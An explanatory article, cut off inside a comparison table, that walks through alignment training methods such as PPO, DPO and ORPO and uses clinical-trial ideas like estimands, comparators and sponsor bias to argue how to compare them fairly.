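# Designing fair head-to-head trials of alignment training methods

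## Alignment training methods and the parts of a clinical trial

Alignment training methods change how an already trained language model behaves, so that its answers fit human preferences or stated rules. A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and it learns to do this from trillions of tokens of existing writing. This first stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue documents but is not yet very good at answering people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it produced George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Alignment training is a large part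 of what turns such a model into a usable assistant.

Researchers have proposed dozens of alignment training methods. A paper that proposes one usually compares it with older methods, and the new method often wins. Medical researchers have long seen similar results. In one set of antipsychotic trials, for example, each sponsor's drug tended to beat its rivals. They have developed tools to make such comparisons fair, and applying those tools to language models requires some vocabulary from both fields.

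### Imitation, preference pairs and the reward model

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The trainer collects prompts with good example answers, but no bad ones, and adjusts the model to make each token of those answers more probable. The loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is the same as in pretraining, except that trainers leave out the prompt tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is lower. Lambert cites OLMo 2, an open model, whose learning rate peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and at 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out that SFT gives every token of every example the same weight, so whoever chose the examples has already made all the judgements of quality.

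Preference pairs add the bad ones. For a prompt $x$, one or more models write two answers, and a person or another language model marks the better. Call the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. To turn such marks into a score, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden score $r$ and the chance that a judge picks one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

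$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have the same score, each is equally likely to be preferred. The higher-scoring answer is preferred 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Real preferences do not quite follow this pattern. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) mentions cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and annotators who want different things.

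A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number, its estimate of $r$. The trainer fits it to the pairs by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is small when the winner scores well above the loser. Trainers commonly make only one pass through the data, because reward models overfit easily.

### Reward minus β times KL divergence

With a reward model in hand, a trainer could simply push the language model towards high scores. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, warn that doing this without any restraint makes the model's text less coherent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore uses an objective with a penalty:

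$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, which assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which training began. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For a single answer, the drift is $d(y) = \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which is positive when $\pi$ assigns the answer a higher probability than $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ does. The KL divergence is the average of $d(y)$ over answers that $\pi$ writes, and it is zero when the two models are identical. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was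 trained on, and without a penalty the model in training can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

The setting β fixes the price of drift. Mathematically the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model's probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled by $Z(x)$ so that they add up to one. If only two answers exist, the reference model gives each 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0, then the best model's probabilities depend only on β.

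| β | Probability of the better answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.69 |

The same reward model can thus produce a mild or near-total change, depending on β. Only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula, so a reward model whose scores spread twice as widely needs a β twice as large for the same effect. A β of 0.05 can therefore have different effects in two laboratories if their reward models score on different scales.

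### What PPO and REINFORCE do with the objective

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning approaches $\pi^*$ by trial and error. The current model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the trainer subtracts β times the log-ratio from each score. An update then makes the higher-scoring answers more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable, and the process repeats with new answers.

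REINFORCE is the plainest version. It treats a whole answer as one action with one penalised score $R$ and updates along

$$(R(x,y) - b)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and the gradient is the direction in which changing them makes the answer more probable. The baseline $b$ is a typical score, which steadies the updates without biasing them. In the variant that Ahmadian and colleagues favour, the model writes several answers to each prompt and the baseline for each is the average score of the others. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has a baseline of 2 and gets a push of +4, while the answer that scored 1 has a baseline of 3.67 and gets a push of −2.67.

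Proximal policy optimization (PPO) works token by token. Alongside the model in training it keeps a value model, which predicts from a half-finished answer how much reward is still to come. The advantage $A_t$ of a token is how much better things turned out than that prediction. PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. If $\rho_t$ is the token's probability now divided by its probability when the model wrote it, PPO maximises

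$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

With ε at 0.2, making a good token more than 1.2 times as probable as it was when the batch was sampled does not increase the objective any further. This training can require up to four large models in memory at once: the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used this sequence of SFT, reward modeling and PPO, with a KL penalty at every token.

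Researchers still disagree about whether PPO's extra machinery is worth using. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO's safeguards suit models that start from random behaviour, whereas a fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. In their runs, PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and switching it off made no meaningful difference to learning.

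### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same $\pi^*$ without a separate reward model and without generating answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the best model and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to one prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The two-answer example confirms it. At β = 0.5 the probabilities went from 50/50 to 88/12, and 0.5 × [log(0.88/0.5) − log(0.12/0.5)] comes to 1, the original gap in reward. One can therefore write the chance that a judge picks $y_w$ in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and train the model to make the recorded choices likely:

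$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here $d$ is the same log-ratio as in the KL divergence, taken once for the winning answer and once for the losing one.

In an example with one pair of answers, β is 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and the reference model gives the winning answer a log-probability of −42 and the losing one −38. Log-probabilities this low are ordinary because the probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of its many tokens. Before training, the model equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Some steps later, the model gives the winner −40 and the loser −41. The winner has gained 2 and the loser has lost 3, a difference of 5. Multiplying by β gives 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.622, and the loss has fallen to 0.474. At β = 0.5, which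 Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same log-probabilities would give a loss of 0.079, so the pair would count as nearly learned.

Suppose instead that the winner had dropped to −44 and the loser to −45. The log-ratios are then −2 and −7, so the difference is still 5 and the loss is still 0.474, even though the winner is less probable than it was at the start. Lambert describes this as a known tendency of DPO. Both answers become less probable, the loser faster, and it is unclear which answers gain the lost probability.

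"The same optimum" describes where DPO would end up given enough suitable data. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at that endpoint, while PPO applies its penalty at every step. They also give a theorem that DPO needs pairs covering the answers of every model training might reach, whereas PPO, which generates new answers during training, needs coverage only of the best model's answers. Researchers still dispute which of the two works better in practice, even though their objectives are equal on paper.

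### What the trainer chooses

A method's name leaves many training choices unspecified. The learning rate sets the size of each update. Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, reached gradually over 150 steps, in batches of 64 pairs. β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and trainers adjust it. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes PPO runs at β = 0.05, lowered to 0.0325 for the larger reward models because those runs benefited from a weaker penalty. The number of epochs is the number of passes through the data, and the best number depends on what one measures. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports SFT models that overfitted after one epoch, as measured by loss on held-out examples, but kept improving with further epochs according to human raters. Trainers also choose which prompts to use,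 whose preferences to collect and which models write the answers. The seed fixes the random choices, such as the order of the examples and, in PPO, the answers the model samples, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models.

Lambert judges that the choice among DPO's many variants matters far less than the starting model and the data. If so, researchers comparing methods are trying to detect a small effect among large ones, and medicine developed clinical trials for this situation.

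### The parts of a clinical trial

A clinical trial gives different treatments to comparable groups of patients and measures what happens. In a trial of a new drug for high blood pressure, each group with its treatment is an *arm*, and the *comparator* is the arm that investigators compare the new drug with. The *dose* is how much of a drug patients take, how often and for how long. Investigators normally settle it in smaller studies before the main trial. The *outcome* is the measurement that decides the result, such as the fall in blood pressure after twelve weeks. The *sponsor* is the organisation that initiates the trial and usually pays for it, very often the drug's manufacturer.

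*Randomisation* means assigning patients to arms by chance. If doctors decided, they might give the new drug to their sickest patients, or to their fittest, and the result would mix the effect of the drug with the effect of who took it. Random assignment prevents any patient trait, including those nobody thought to measure, from affecting which arm a patient enters. The groups may still differ by chance, but statistical methods can estimate the likely size of those differences.

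*Blinding* means keeping people from knowing which treatment each patient gets. Without it, patients on the new drug may report feeling better because they know they are on it, their doctors may treat them differently, and an assessor with a stake in the result may interpret an ambiguous scan generously. Blinding matters more when the outcome depends more on judgement.

A *placebo* is an inert treatment made to look like the real one. A trial against placebo tests whether a drug does anything beyond the effects of time and the experience of being treated. Comparative effectiveness research tests existing treatments against one another, which helps a doctor choose among several working drugs. A new drug can pass its placebo trial and still be worse than an old one. If the new drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points more than placebo and the old one by 12, a patient who switches to the new drug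 is 4 points worse off.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Much of the vocabulary of clinical trials applies directly to comparisons of alignment training methods. In the summarisation experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, the arms included DPO, PPO and plain imitation of the winning answers, all trained from the same SFT version of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. The outcome was how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred an arm's summary to one written by a person. The judge was blinded in the sense that it saw the summaries in random order, labelled only A and B. The researchers, who had invented DPO, correspond to the sponsor. The SFT model without further training corresponds to a placebo. Beating it shows that a method has some effect, but not whether an older method would have done more. In medicine, there is an ethical reason to avoid placebos where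 a good treatment exists, because some patients would go without it. That reason doesn't apply to copies of a language model, so it doesn't discourage experimenters from choosing a weak comparator.

Randomising patients has no direct counterpart in a trial of alignment training methods, because the experimenter can apply both methods to identical copies of one starting model, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. Both trained models can then answer the same test prompts. This removes the differences between groups that randomisation exists to manage, but the starting model may still suit one method better than another. DPO, for example, uses that model both as the starting point for training and as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the loss, and Rafailov and colleagues advise that it be the model that wrote the preference pairs, or a close stand-in. Randomisation still has a smaller role in choosing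 the test prompts and the order in which a judge sees the answers.

Blinding matters mainly for the judges in these trials, because the trained models do not report on their own recovery as patients do.

The main difference is in the treatment. A large drug trial tests a fixed molecule at a dose chosen beforehand, whereas a training method has settings, such as the learning rate, that the trainer can change after seeing the result and then run again. Lambert recommends that people building a model try ten learning rates over a wide range, repeat within the best region, then run several seeds on the best settings and keep the strongest result. This is good advice for a product, where only the final model matters. In a comparison, it is like treating one patient repeatedly and reporting the best recovery, and it favours whichever method got more attempts.

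The sources of variation also differ. In a drug trial, most variation comes from differences between patients, while in a trial of training methods it comes from the seed, the training data, the test prompts and randomness in the model's answers. Lambert reports that when the Olmo 3 project repeatedly tested the same finished models, scores varied with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These figures exclude variation from training. If the starting model is the patient, training with a new seed gives the same patient the same treatment again, and a thousand test prompts are a thousand measurements of one patient after one course of treatment. Those measurements can show precisely how good that trained model is, but more training runs are needed to learn how the method would perform with another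 seed or starting model.

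## What counts as the method under test

Researchers need to say exactly which difference the training runs should measure before they plan them. Clinical statisticians call this target the *estimand*. The standard definition is in the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the American edition of an international guideline for drug regulators. An estimand is a precise description of a treatment effect, and trialists should fix it in advance. The estimator is the method used to calculate the effect, and the estimate is the resulting number.

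A full description names the treatments, the patient population, the variable recorded for each patient, and the summary that turns those records into one comparison. It also covers *intercurrent events*, which happen after treatment starts and change what a measurement means or whether it exists. The usual example is a patient who stops taking the drug.

In a trial of alignment training methods, the treatment is a method together with its settings and the rule for choosing them. The population is the range of starting models and training data that the result should cover. The variable could be a judge model's preference on a test prompt, and the summary could be a difference in win rates. A training run that collapses and leaves a model producing gibberish is an intercurrent event. One team might keep the broken model and count its low score, while another might lower the learning rate,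 train again and count only the new model. The two teams would be estimating different things, and the second team's estimate would leave out the failed runs that users of an unstable method will have to deal with.

### Three meanings of "better"

The claim "A is better than B" does not specify the treatment, so it can mean at least three things. Let $S(m,h)$ be the average score of method $m$ with settings $h$.

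- **Loss only:** $S(A,h) - S(B,h)$. Does swapping one loss function for another matter when everything else stays fixed?
- **Tuned:** $\max_h S(A,h) - \max_h S(B,h)$. Which method is best when each gets its own best settings?
- **Out of the box:** $S(A,h_A) - S(B,h_B)$, where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the settings that each method's inventors recommend. Which method works best for someone who just follows the instructions?

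If method A scores 20 with its published settings and 30 after tuning, while method B scores 25 and 27, then it is correct both that B is better with published settings and that A is better after tuning.

The loss-only version is hard to define precisely because β multiplies a different quantity in each loss, so using the same β for every method does not treat them equally. An experimenter can hold the data, starting model and batch size fixed, but in practice β and the learning rate have to vary by method even when only the loss is under study.

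### Explanatory and pragmatic trials

Medical researchers faced the same ambiguity. In 1967, the French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch argued that trialists were mixing up two aims. An *explanatory* trial tests how a treatment works, and a *pragmatic* trial helps someone choose between treatments.

Their example, which *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials* retells, is a drug that might make tumours more sensitive to radiotherapy. Patients take it for 30 days before radiotherapy begins. Investigators who want to know whether the drug sensitises tumours should delay radiotherapy in both arms, so that only the drug differs. Investigators who want to know which treatment to give should start the comparison group's radiotherapy immediately, because doctors would do so in practice, as *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control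 trials* points out. The delay is then part of the new treatment, and any harm it does counts against the drug. Answering both questions requires a third arm, so that one control group starts radiotherapy immediately and the other waits.

Most trials fall somewhere between the explanatory and pragmatic extremes. *The PRECIS-2 tool* (Loudon, Treweek and colleagues, 2015) introduced a planning tool that divides a trial's design into nine domains, including eligibility, setting, primary outcome and flexibility in how practitioners deliver the treatment. Trialists rate each domain from 1 (explanatory) to 5 (pragmatic), as *Framing the conversation* describes.

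Loss-only comparisons are explanatory. Whether out-of-the-box and tuned comparisons are pragmatic depends on the user. An out-of-the-box comparison is realistic for people who keep the default settings. A tuned comparison is realistic for a laboratory that routinely sweeps dozens of settings, but it describes ideal conditions for a team that can do only three runs.

### Splitting ORPO into two stages

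Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, a paper later accepted at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, compared eight methods that, like DPO, learn from preference pairs without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Six of them normally follow a separate SFT stage. The other two, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), do both jobs at once, starting from the pretrained model. ORPO's loss is

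$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log \pi(y_w\mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\big(o(y_w) - o(y_l)\big), \qquad o(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{1-\pi(y\mid x)}$$

where π is the answer's probability after an adjustment for length. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the winning answer. The second compares the log-odds of the two answers, and λ sets its weight. There is no frozen reference model and no β.

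The researchers changed ORPO in two ways so that they could compare all eight methods on equal terms. They ran SFT first and then trained on the second term of ORPO's loss alone, and they multiplied the log-odds by a new parameter β, where β = 1 gives the original term. They made the same changes to ASFT.

Their first experiment tested the separate SFT stage, with β left at 1. The starting model was the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, and all the data came from UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs. SFT used the winning answers from those pairs, so the two-stage arms saw no extra data. For ORPO and ASFT as published, the researchers searched three learning rates and four values of λ, with one or two passes through the data, for up to 24 combinations. For the two-stage versions, they searched three learning rates, with a single pass after SFT. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval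 2 and ArenaHard, two benchmarks in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a fixed rival. The AlpacaEval figures below are corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | ArenaHard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ORPO as published | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
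| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

ORPO gained 9.3 points on AlpacaEval with an eighth as many settings to choose from, so extra tuning doesn't explain the gain. ASFT gained less, going from 14.5 to 16.4. It is fair to say that ORPO matches DPO on AlpacaEval, where the reported uncertainty is about 0.8 points on each score, but two-stage ORPO was still 2.2 points behind DPO on ArenaHard.

The third row of the table is the most informative. Adding an SFT stage while keeping ORPO's full loss did not help. Results improved only when the researchers also removed the SFT term from the loss. A plausible reason is that this term keeps training the model to imitate after imitation has stopped being useful, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

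This comparison resembles the three-arm radiotherapy trial. The arms here are DPO after SFT, ORPO as published, and ORPO rebuilt to match DPO's pipeline. Published ORPO scored 8.6 points below DPO, which matters to someone about to follow the ORPO recipe. The rebuilt version scored 0.7 points above DPO, which bears on whether the odds-ratio loss is any worse than DPO's. Someone who saw only the first result would probably blame the loss function for a problem with the pipeline.

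### Giving every method its own β

The second experiment compared all eight methods with tuned hyperparameters. SFT now used UltraChat, a separate set of about 208,000 conversations, and preference training then used UltraFeedback. The researchers tried at least six values of β for each method, generally with four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶.

Tuning β raised ORPO's AlpacaEval score by 3.46 points and ASFT's by 8.27, compared with β = 1. On a simpler summarisation task with a 3B model, ASFT's win rate rose by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. A method that looks hopeless at β = 1 may only be badly dosed. (The 3.46 and the earlier 9.3 should not be added together, because the two experiments used different SFT data.)

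These are the 8B results on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The loss type is explained below.

| Method | Loss type | Best β | Best score (%) | Mean of three best runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | pairwise | 0.5 | 28.25 | 25.67 |
| IPO | pairwise | 0.001 | 28.18 | 27.07 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 1.0 | 27.65 | 26.99 |
| DPO | pairwise | 0.003 | 26.82 | 26.16 |
| NCA | pointwise | 0.0003 | 23.21 | 22.51 |
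| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 0.0003 | 23.19 | 22.75 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 0.003 | 23.15 | 22.52 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 0.1 | 20.82 | 20.26 |

The best values of β differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so a comparison at the same β would have been meaningless here.

The winner also differs between the last two columns. ORPO has the highest single score, but DPO has a higher average across each method's three best combinations of β and learning rate. Deciding which method is "best when tuned" therefore also requires deciding how lucky or thorough the tuner is. Unless the tuner can find ORPO's best setting exactly, rather than just get near it, IPO or DPO is the better choice.

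### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues concluded that it mattered whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise, but that the choice of score inside the loss, log-ratio or log-odds, made little difference. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, whereas a pointwise loss separately pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down.

Suppose the winner scores 1 and the loser −1. With β at 1, the loss in DPO's pairwise form is $-\log\sigma(2)$, or 0.13, and in ASFT's pointwise form it is $-\log\sigma(1)-\log\sigma(1)$, or 0.63. Now add 2 to both scores, giving 3 and 1. The ranking and the gap are the same, and the pairwise loss is still 0.13. The pointwise loss more than doubles, to 1.36, because the losing answer now has a positive score. Some of pointwise training therefore goes toward correcting the overall level of scores for each prompt,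 which doesn't affect which answer ranks higher. In a toy experiment with very small networks, the researchers added a bonus to both answers for about half the prompts. Networks trained on pointwise losses removed more of the bonus than those trained on pairwise losses and, at intermediate sizes, ranked the answers less accurately. Networks with enough capacity could remove the bonus and still rank the answers accurately.

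At 8B, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones, by 5.1 points on average. Tuning effort doesn't explain this, since the paper's grids come to roughly 67 combinations for the pairwise methods and 112 for the pointwise ones. The cleanest contrast is between ORPO (pairwise) and ASFT (pointwise), because they use the same log-odds score, and ORPO beat ASFT by 7.4 points.

The researchers also ran a permutation test. They assigned the labels "pairwise" and "pointwise" to the eight scores in every possible way, with four of each, and counted how often the relabelled groups differed by at least as much as the real ones. Of the 70 possible assignments, the real one produced the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. This is the smallest value the test can produce. It results whenever the two groups' scores don't overlap, whether the groups are five points apart or a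 tenth of a point, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

The p-value is also meaningful only if the grouping did not depend on the scores. Sorting eight results by score and then labeling the top four as a group gives 0.014 every time. The paper doesn't describe a registered plan. It asked an open-ended question about which factors affect quality, and it discussed several ways of classifying the methods, including by type of score.

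There is some room for judgement in the labels as well. Cal-DPO counts as pointwise, but its loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) + \Big(r_w - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(r_l + \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the log-ratios of the winning and losing answers. The first term is pairwise. Moving Cal-DPO to the other group would make the split five against three, with 56 possible assignments. On the AlpacaEval scores above, the real one would then rank second, for a p-value of 0.036 and an average gap of 4.4 points. The finding survives, somewhat weakened.

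Better evidence comes from work done after the grouping was public, because nobody could have chosen the labels to fit the results. The researchers had already named pairwise against pointwise as the key factor in the first version of the paper, which covered chat and summarisation with models of up to 8B. A later version added mathematics problems with checkable answers, using Qwen2.5 models. The groups scored about the same at 7B, but at 14B the four original pairwise methods averaged between 31.5% and 32.8% correct, and the four pointwise ones between 30.8% and 31.0%. The researchers also took two scores from other papers and put each into both kinds of loss. At 14B, the pairwise version did better both times, by 2.4 points and 0.9 points. These gaps are smaller than those on AlpacaEval.

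### Is two-stage ORPO still ORPO?

Hong, Lee and Thorne, who introduced ORPO in 2024, put the words "monolithic" and "without reference model" in their paper's title. The two-stage version is no longer monolithic. It has lost one of the two terms in its loss and gained a setting. What remains is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,o(y_w) - o(y_l)\,]\big)$$

which is DPO's loss with log-odds in place of log-ratios. It is closer still to SimPO, which uses plain log-probabilities and a fixed margin. One can object that the differences between the algorithms are a blur partly because the experimenters rewrote the algorithms to resemble one another. The single-stage design was the most distinctive thing about ORPO, and the comparison removed it before the tuned contest began.

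A published method is a bundle of choices, and its name doesn't show which of them produce its results. The argument for unifying methods is that users can take the bundle apart, keep the useful piece and combine it with something else. If researchers had compared only whole bundles, they would still believe that the odds ratio was inferior to DPO's log-ratio, when it performs about as well. The SFT stage that the rebuilt ORPO needs also requires little data. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that a tenth of UltraChat, about 21,000 conversations, gave nearly the same final quality as the whole set. They also tried equalising the methods by running them all straight from the pretrained model, but each did worse than it had after full SFT.

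When β is close to zero, $\sigma$ of anything multiplied by β is close to one half, so the gradients of ORPO's and ASFT's preference terms both point along $\nabla o(y_w) - \nabla o(y_l)$. The methods that use log-ratios also share a gradient direction in this limit. Within each family, the learning rate can then make up for differences in gradient size. But tuned ASFT did not match tuned ORPO, so the limit does not settle what happens at the settings people use.

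Both sides are right, but about different estimands. The unified comparison is a good explanatory trial of loss functions and a poor pragmatic trial of ORPO as published. In the FDA guideline's useful wording, a treatment can be "intervention A added to background therapy B, dosed as required", and here SFT is the background therapy. The label "SFT on UltraChat, then the odds-ratio loss with tuned β" would make the treatment clear, whereas "ORPO" could refer to either of two treatments whose scores differ by nine points. If the budget allows, the trial should include the published form as a further arm, as the first experiment did.

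Unifying the methods also requires deciding which features to equalise. The later version of the paper kept the length adjustment only for the methods whose inventors had used it, so SimPO, ORPO and ASFT had it and DPO did not. Another team might reasonably have given it to all eight methods or to none. Each choice produces a slightly different trial and can bias the result, even if the tuning budget stays the same.

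### DPO on fresh samples

Researchers often use the name DPO for two methods that share a loss but get their preference pairs differently. In the original method, the pairs exist before training begins. In *online* DPO, the model being trained writes new answers as it goes, a reward model or judge model marks the better answer in each pair, and the DPO loss then updates the model. The DPO arm in Spangher and colleagues' comparison used the online method.

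If the question is only about the loss, original and online DPO are the same treatment applied to different data. For any other question, they are quite different. Online DPO requires generating answers during training and usually a reward model, both of which the original avoids, but the fresh samples reduce DPO's coverage problem. Results for online DPO are therefore limited evidence about the original, just as a trial of a drug infusion adjusted after every blood test would be limited evidence about the same drug taken as a fixed daily pill.

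One way to decide whether a variant still counts as the original method is by what the user has to supply. Two-stage ORPO, in the first experiment, needed only the preference pairs that the published version uses. Online DPO needs a source of judgements throughout training, and the quality of that source becomes part of the treatment. By this standard, online DPO is further from DPO than two-stage ORPO is from ORPO, even though online DPO leaves the loss unchanged. Gorbatovski and colleagues limit their conclusions to training on fixed preference data, so the advantage of pairwise losses may or may not carry over to online training.

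## The choice of comparator

A new training method might beat the unmodified starting model, an older method at its default settings, or that same older method run by someone who knows how to get good results from it. A paper can describe any of these results as an improvement over existing work, but they support very different conclusions.

### Four kinds of comparator

*No treatment* means the starting model with no further training. In the summarisation experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, this was the SFT version of GPT-J. A no-treatment comparator resembles a placebo only loosely, because a patient on placebo still gets the appointments, the attention and the pills, just without the active ingredient, while the starting model gets no additional data or training.

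A *trivial treatment* comes closer to a real placebo. It gives the model the same data and a similar amount of training in the simplest way available, leaving out only the idea under test. In the summarisation experiment, one arm was trained only to imitate the winning answers. It did not improve significantly on the SFT model, so DPO's gain was more than the effect of extra training on good summaries.

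The *usual treatment* is the method practitioners normally use, at their normal settings, such as PPO from a public code library. The *best available treatment, well delivered* is the strongest known method, used by someone who can get a strong result from it. Delivery matters because a trial can name an old drug as its comparator but give it at a third of its effective dose.

Two methods can both comfortably beat a model trained with neither, so a direct comparison is more useful for choosing between them. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge answers to 100 dialogue prompts. Against the SFT model, PPO won 58 times and lost 13, and DPO won 53 times and lost 16. Against DPO, PPO won 42 times, lost 30 and tied 28.

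If two methods have been tested against the same comparator but not each other, their win rates can be used to estimate the result of a direct trial, provided the Bradley–Terry model holds. Rafailov's team reported win rates against human-written summaries of 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO. These correspond to score leads over the human summaries of log(0.61/0.39) = 0.447 and log(0.57/0.43) = 0.282. DPO's lead over PPO should therefore be 0.165, which gives a predicted win rate of σ(0.165), or 54%. In a direct comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO 54% of the time and human raters chose it 58% of the time, although DPO's sampling temperature (how randomly a model picks its tokens) was slightly higher in that test. The method fails if the win rates have different comparators, so a 61% win rate against human-written summaries can't be ranked against a 69% win rate against an SFT model.

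### Comparators in drug trials

Drug companies choose weak comparators more often than other funders do. *The Effects of Industry Sponsorship on Comparator Selection in Trial Registrations* (Dunn, Mandl and colleagues, 2013) used a public registry to examine 228 drug trials for six psychiatric and neurological conditions in children. Only 25 of the trials compared one drug with another, while 102 used a placebo and 101 used neither. An active drug was the comparator in 8% of industry-funded trials (12 of 152) and 17% of the rest (13 of 76, p = 0.04). The ratio was similar among trials for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder alone (8 of 70 against 8 of 36), so the difference probably isn't just due to companies studying different conditions. Selective publication can't explain it, because the registry lists a trial's arms whether or not anyone publishes the results.

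A placebo is sometimes the right choice. None of the 47 autism trials used an active drug as comparator, but there was little evidence that any drug worked for autism. The lack of active comparators is harder to excuse in epilepsy. Ten new epilepsy drugs had reached the American market since 2000, yet only 2 of the 38 seizure trials compared drugs with each other, and neither had industry funding.

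*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (Gazendam, Slawaska-Eng and colleagues, 2022) found the same tendency in 157 trials of biologics (drugs that come from living organisms) published in three leading medical journals between 2018 and 2020. Probably 68% of the industry trials used a placebo or no comparator, against 49% of the others. The abstract gives 78% for industry, but the counts in the paper's table give 68% (79 of 116) and reproduce the reported test statistic.

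Industry trials also had positive results more often than trials without industry funding (85% against 67%). The paper provides little evidence on whether the choice of comparator explains this. Within each type of comparator, the difference between industry and other trials was not significant, but the samples were small. The reported figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports that trials without industry funding had positive results 71% of the time against active comparators and 80% of the time otherwise, which cannot average to 67%.

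### Five comparisons of DPO, PPO and REINFORCE

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about which of these three methods works best. In addition to the comparisons by Rafailov's and Xu's teams, Ahmadian and colleagues argued for REINFORCE, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports further tests, and *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger benchmark. In the table, "HH" is Anthropic's public set of preference pairs about helpful and harmless answers.

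| Comparison | Authors' interest | Models and data | Tuning | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Invented DPO | GPT-J 6B on Reddit summaries; smaller models on film reviews and HH | Very little for DPO; extra work on PPO for film reviews | Mostly win rate, GPT-4 as judge | DPO ahead of PPO |
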